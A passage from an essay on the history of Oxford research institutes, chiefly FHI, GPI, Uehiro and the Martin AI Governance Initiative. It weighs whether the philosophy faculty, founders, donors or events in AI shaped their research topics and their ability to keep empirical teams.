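Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the moral argument for longtermism. Suppose, with invented figures, that a charity can either save 1,000 people who will otherwise die this year or reduce by one in a million the chance of a future catastrophe that would kill ten billion people. The second option saves 10,000 lives on average, so anyone who adds up the benefits will choose it. But it gives each of the ten billion only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved, while the first option saves all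 1,000 people from dying this year.

Curran argues that future people typically have only very weak claims to this kind of help. Many moral philosophers deny that weak claims can add up to outweigh strong ones. If they are right, the total benefit to future people is a much weaker reason to favor longtermism. Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste depends on adding up benefits in this way. But ordinary safety measures also give each person a tiny reduction in risk, and most people think many of these measures are worth paying for, which is a difficulty for Curran's side.

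David Thorstad, who had challenged the calculations behind the astronomical waste argument, was a visiting fellow at the institute in the summer term of 2026. The institute therefore does host people who work on FHI's questions about the far future, but those who have worked on them most directly criticize FHI's answers.

The two institutes overlap more on how to make AI reflect human values, which FHI's technical researchers studied as a safety problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that developers need a rule for combining judgements because they train AI on the judgements of people who disagree. It recommends that they draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. This approach gives a formal version of Tasioulas's question about who should choose an AI system's values.

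In 2021 Prunkl, who had come to the institute from FHI, published a paper with Allan Dafoe and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, among others. They examined requirements for AI researchers to discuss the wider effects of their work on society.

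## Did the philosophy faculty shape the research?

The claim that being based in a philosophy faculty favoured abstract, long-range and moral questions can mean two things. The faculty may have steered its researchers towards such questions, so that someone who would otherwise have studied arms treaties wrote about moral theory. Or it may have let people choose their questions but made it hard to keep a team of social scientists or engineers together. Steering should be visible in what people published while the faculty hosted them, and trouble keeping teams in who left and who never got a post.

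Three other Oxford groups help separate the two claims. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) worked in the same faculty on questions close to FHI's from 2018 until it closed in 2025. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's former neighbour, left the faculty in October 2024. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative studies AI policy outside the faculty.

### How a host could influence research

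A faculty can shape research through its ordinary decisions about jobs and money, without telling anyone what to study. FHI's early appointment panels favoured candidates whose work philosophers could follow, which narrowed the choice. But such a panel favours familiar work, which need not be abstract. A candidate who wrote about consent in hospitals would probably have had an easier interview than one who modelled an AI race with equations. Much of FHI's most abstract research also came from people outside philosophy.

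The faculty's idea of good research may even have steered FHI towards nearer-term topics, since researchers who wanted the philosophers' approval had good reason to avoid the far future. In FHI's early years, research on human enhancement had an academic audience and an EU grant, while research on human extinction had neither. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics at first met with "sneers of derision".

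Senior posts are harder to arrange in some disciplines than in others. Bostrom complained to Ough that when the person who teaches ancient philosophy retires after 40 years, the faculty hires another person to teach ancient philosophy. This was a caricature, but the faculty does have to replace its teachers, and an economist can't teach Aristotle in a philosopher's place. The need to fill teaching posts limits who can stay for a whole career more than it limits what researchers study while they are there.

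Control over spending can favour abstract research without anyone intending it. Suppose a philosopher and a political scientist each win £100,000. The philosopher hires one research assistant, so the faculty office has one contract to process. The political scientist needs a survey company, two translators and a programmer, which means four contracts, some of them with outside firms. A slow office delays the survey more than the philosopher's project. Moral philosophers seldom need outside software engineers, but FHI's pandemic forecasters wanted to hire some, and they lost their grant partly for that reason.

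Neighbours are the weakest of these influences. FHI worked beside the Uehiro Centre until 2021 but did not become a centre for medical ethics. Sandberg also describes FHI's members attending demography workshops, insurance conferences and geopolitics meetings, and giving technical support to the pharmacology department. In its last years, when its neighbours were effective altruist charities, FHI started programmes on digital minds and on the physical limits of what future civilisations could achieve. Those subjects are remote, but the governance team had just left, and its departure would have made FHI's research look more remote wherever the institute was housed.

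### Founders, donors and timing

Founders often choose their research questions before they have an institute. FHI announced on its first website, in October 2005, that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". In the last version of its mission statement, from 2020, it still promised work on big-picture questions and a flourishing long-term future. By then it had changed its main funder and dropped its main early subject.

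Donors also influenced the research. James Martin's school, FHI's first funder, assigned it to look for long-term, overarching issues while the school's other institutes took more specific topics. Later funders also gave money for particular subjects, such as enhancement (the EU) and insurance (Amlin). Elon Musk gave £1 million for research on AI in 2015, according to Cherwell.

Timing is another possible explanation. A political scientist who joined FHI in 2008 would have found few AI laws to compare and hardly any officials to interview about them. Research on the safety of real systems was not possible until suitable systems existed. One later test, of whether AI models give truthful answers, could not have been run on the software of 2008. Ough reports that FHI's Owain Evans and two research scholars helped to create this test, and that major developers were still using it in 2024.

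Sandberg writes that FHI's policy work grew in the years just before the pandemic, and he names eight people from FHI whom the British parliament invited to speak. FHI researchers also helped write a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and several junior researchers worked in government for a time. The Faculty of Philosophy hosted FHI throughout, so any pressure it put on researchers to avoid practical questions was not very effective.

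### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI is the best comparison with FHI because the two shared a faculty and a major donor. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million promised by two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director. The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* describes its purpose as working on unresolved questions that are crucial for people who want to do the most good, counting everyone's good impartially.

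Ough called GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", and its activities would have been familiar even to an Oxford professor who had never heard of existential risk. GPI published in leading journals of philosophy and economics. It held 20 workshops and two memorial lecture series, one for the philosopher Derek Parfit and one for the economist Tony Atkinson. It also ran a training programme for economists who had not yet started a doctorate, and lists 14 places they went on to, including MIT, Stanford and Chicago.

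The research topics were less conventional than the format. In the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern called GPI the closest thing to FHI at Oxford at the time. Sandberg credits FHI with a paper on economic growth and existential risk by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, which GPI also lists among its working papers.

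The table gives a new count, by discipline, of the papers on GPI's closing list. It leaves out books and any economics papers on animal welfare and charitable giving, and two papers appear under both philosophy and psychology.

| Discipline | Papers | With at least one author on GPI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 101 | 84 |
| Economics | 43 | 15 |
| Psychology | 19 | 19 |

Forty of the philosophy papers are about future generations, extinction and the value of larger or smaller populations. Most of these are normative or conceptual work on the far future, as one would expect if the research had been steered. But the philosophers disagreed about longtermism. Greaves and William MacAskill argued for it, while David Thorstad wrote his criticisms of it while on GPI's staff.

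For seven years, the faculty hosted plenty of empirical work by the economists and psychologists. Nine economics papers are on evidence and policy-making, including a study of how policymakers change their beliefs and another of how they use local knowledge and formal evidence. The psychologists surveyed experts on when computers might have conscious minds. They also studied what makes people act unilaterally, a problem FHI had already modelled mathematically and illustrated with some historical examples.

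FHI's freeze on fundraising did not apply to GPI. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 towards GPI's running costs after an earlier grant in August 2022, and two more grants totalling £2,395,000 after February 2023. Part of this money went through the university, so the faculty evidently had no general objection to the donor.

The rest went through Effective Ventures, the charity that sponsored GovAI. That could have spared GPI some of the paperwork that frustrated FHI, but FHI seems to have had similar help. *barkbellowroar's quick takes*, a series of posts by a pseudonymous effective altruist, notes that the charity's 2021–22 accounts grouped FHI and GPI together and showed spending on their offices.

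Ough presented GPI in November 2024 as having survived the faculty's bureaucracy. It closed at the end of July 2025. The closing page gives no reason and states only that other interested researchers will take up many of the institute's questions. barkbellowroar, who reported the closure on the forum, did not suggest a cause either.

Nobody has shown that the faculty made the decision to close GPI, so it should not be counted among the institutes that the faculty drove out. A donor may have lost interest, or the staff may have chosen to stop. GPI's history does show that the faculty could host research on extinction and the far future without imposing the restrictions it placed on FHI. FHI's subject matter is therefore a poor explanation for its troubles. Its conduct and size are better explanations, because GPI differed from FHI more in those respects.

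### Two institutes outside the faculty

The Uehiro Centre left the faculty six months after FHI closed and became the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which belongs to the Humanities Division rather than to any one faculty. The University of Oxford's *Director* (2026), an advertisement for the institute's directorship, credits the change to support from the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education. It mentions no dispute with the philosophers and says the institute still works closely with them.

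The advertisement describes the institute as "interdisciplinary by nature" and lists subjects from law and medicine to AI, theology and business. Yet the institute wants a director with "a commitment to philosophical methodology". It has moved out of the faculty administratively but kept its philosophical approach. If the faculty had been holding it back from empirical research, its work should now be changing, but two years is too short to tell.

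The faculty's earlier record is more useful evidence. For over twenty years, it hosted a centre that studied practical moral questions, many of them about patients and doctors. This would fit a preference for normative work, but not a preference for long-term questions.

The search for a director opened on 8 July 2026, with applications due by 2 September. Thomas Douglas, a professor of applied philosophy, took over as interim director on 1 October while the division looks for a permanent one, according to the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*.

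Douglas's appointment should provide continuity. His predecessor, Roger Crisp, will stay on as a senior research fellow and professor of moral philosophy, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New Interim Director for UOI*.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, part of the Oxford Martin School, has a very different staff. Its leaders are Trager, the international relations specialist who also works with GovAI, and Osborne, the machine-learning professor who co-wrote the study of jobs and automation. The initiative describes itself as one of the few centres in the world that study AI governance from both technical and policy perspectives.

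Fazl Barez, the technical director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is one of its senior researchers. Marta Ziosi, a postdoctoral researcher, studies standards for general-purpose AI and has served as a vice-chair for the European Union's code of practice, according to the AI Standards Hub. The initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* lists new affiliates, including a statistician, a former banker who studies AI's risks to the financial system, and a researcher at the think tank RAND who works on testing advanced models.

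The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative works partly on what it calls technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. Suppose a law requires companies to report any model above a certain size. Someone has to work out whether an inspector could detect an unreported model, and a legal scholar can't do that alone. According to *Technical AI Governance*, the initiative does such research itself and also pays for doctoral students in the computer science and engineering departments.

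Recent publications include *Agentic inequality*, a proposal to tax AI use, a system for building tests of advanced models, and a study of how earlier turns in a conversation trap language models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) had 29 authors, including Trager and several of the initiative's outside affiliates. By the labels used for the other institutes, these publications are mainly policy design and empirical or technical work.

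The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* credits the initiative with informing debates at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States. This is the host's own publicity and names no rule that changed as a result. Ziosi's part in the European code is firmer evidence that officials use the initiative's expertise.

The initiative also looks beyond the present, however. The tax proposal is about the economic risks of artificial general intelligence, and another paper describes how several countries could develop advanced AI together. Working outside philosophy has not made the initiative focus much less on the long term. It addresses few purely moral questions, but people who study treaties and machine learning would be unlikely to write about those wherever they worked.

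### Do the predictions hold?

Each explanation implies something different about the six groups. The table gives the main prediction in each case and the result.

| Group | The faculty steered research | Founders chose it | Donors chose it | Events in AI drove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Mostly abstract work: partly holds | Far-future questions from the start: holds | Topics follow money: holds for insurance, less well for AI | More AI policy after about 2015: holds |
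| GovAI | Empirical work only after leaving: fails | Political science from the start: holds | Little change after leaving, with the same main funder: partly holds | More policy advice as governments act: holds |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Abstract, moral and remote work: holds except for the horizon | Moral and legal philosophy: holds | AI ethics in a humanities setting: holds | Mostly work on present systems: holds |
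| GPI | Little empirical work: fails for economics and psychology | Research on how to do the most good: holds | Similar work to GovAI, which shared a main donor: fails | More papers on AI in later years: holds |
| Uehiro | More empirical work after October 2024: too early to tell | Practical ethics under either host: holds so far | Ethics under either host: holds so far | No clear prediction |
| Martin initiative | More policy and less moral theory: holds | Politics and machine learning: holds | Not enough public information on its donors | Work on current rules and models: holds |

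The founders' interests match the research in every row, but this is weaker evidence of their influence than it seems, because founders tend to choose hosts that suit them and universities appoint directors who suit the host. The Martin initiative, for example, would probably do policy research whether its leaders or its host shaped its work. The most informative cases are those in which one factor changed while others stayed much the same.

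GovAI changed hosts in 2021 but kept its main funder and many of its people, and the share of its work that was empirical stayed almost the same. GPI and FHI shared a host but had different founders. GPI built up economics and psychology, while FHI put more into AI safety, biosecurity and governance. Both comparisons make it unlikely that the faculty steered everyone in one direction.

Grants from Open Philanthropy offer a similar test of donors' influence. Open Philanthropy funded moral philosophy at GPI, biosecurity at FHI and policy research at GovAI. A donor that funded such varied work could decide which groups grew, but its money doesn't explain why one wrote about population ethics and another about Chinese computer chips. Open Philanthropy and all three groups shared a general concern about catastrophes and the long-term future, so donors explain that shared focus better than they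 explain the groups' methods.

GPI's list also supports the explanation from timing. GPI opened in 2018, but every dated paper on AI or digital minds is from 2022 or later. Journals are slow, so some of that research must have begun earlier, but philosophers in an unchanged faculty still moved towards AI at about the same time as everyone else. Timing can't explain why they asked whether machines deserve moral consideration while the Martin initiative asked how to test them, but training probably can.

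The Institute for Ethics in AI offers the strongest evidence that the host faculty shaped research. Most of its senior posts were designed for philosophers whom the rest of the faculty would accept as equals, so its research is largely normative and conceptual. But the university chose philosophy because it wanted philosophical research. The faculty was carrying out that choice, not diverting the institute from its purpose. Legal scholars produced the policy design work on the institute's list.

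The case that the faculty steered the research is weak, and any influence it had on the time horizon may have favored present-day questions. The faculty's other long-lived institute studied present-day ethics, and its newest one mostly studies AI that people already use. FHI looked further ahead because Bostrom and his first funder wanted it to.

### Keeping empirical teams

The second claim is better supported. FHI did recruit people from other disciplines, mostly on short contracts, and Ough reports that it had many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The difficulty came later, when someone needed a senior post, a promotion or a quick decision about a grant. GovAI's departure fits this pattern, although Dafoe's job at DeepMind was the immediate cause.

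GPI had fewer conflicts with the faculty, but its empirical research also depended on a small number of staff. Only about a third of its economics papers had an author on the staff, compared with more than four-fifths of its philosophy papers. Affiliates with jobs at other universities wrote many of the rest. One researcher, Lucius Caviola, wrote or co-wrote all 19 psychology papers, so GPI might have had almost none if he had left in 2020.

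This may have been a sensible plan, since a small institute can influence economics more cheaply by working with economists elsewhere than by hiring them. But a faculty that couldn't offer economists a career would produce the same figures, and the list alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The choice of an economist, Vivalt, to succeed Greaves as director seems to be only weak evidence against Sandberg's complaint about senior appointments. Vivalt explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto and would return that autumn to teach. Toronto kept her permanent post open, so the philosophy faculty could have an economist in charge of an institute without having to find a place for her afterwards.

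Crisp has finished his term as director of the Uehiro Institute and remains a professor of moral philosophy at Oxford. A political scientist who ran an institute in the philosophy faculty would have no such post to return to unless another department had agreed to provide one. This risk is greatest for senior people, who have the most to lose by leaving a secure job elsewhere.

Some of this also happened to philosophers. The freeze stopped FHI from hiring them too, and GPI's philosophers lost their institute along with its economists. By late 2024, FHI's moral philosopher Toby Ord had moved on to AI governance work at the Martin School. Showing that the faculty treated other disciplines worse would require its records of proposed appointments, with the candidates' fields and the reasons for each refusal, and the faculty has not published any.

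The Institute for Ethics in AI got around this obstacle by sharing two senior posts with other departments. Such an arrangement requires a second department that is interested in the person, and it takes time to negotiate. FHI had dozens of people on short contracts and poor relations with its own host, so it was badly placed to negotiate shared posts one at a time.
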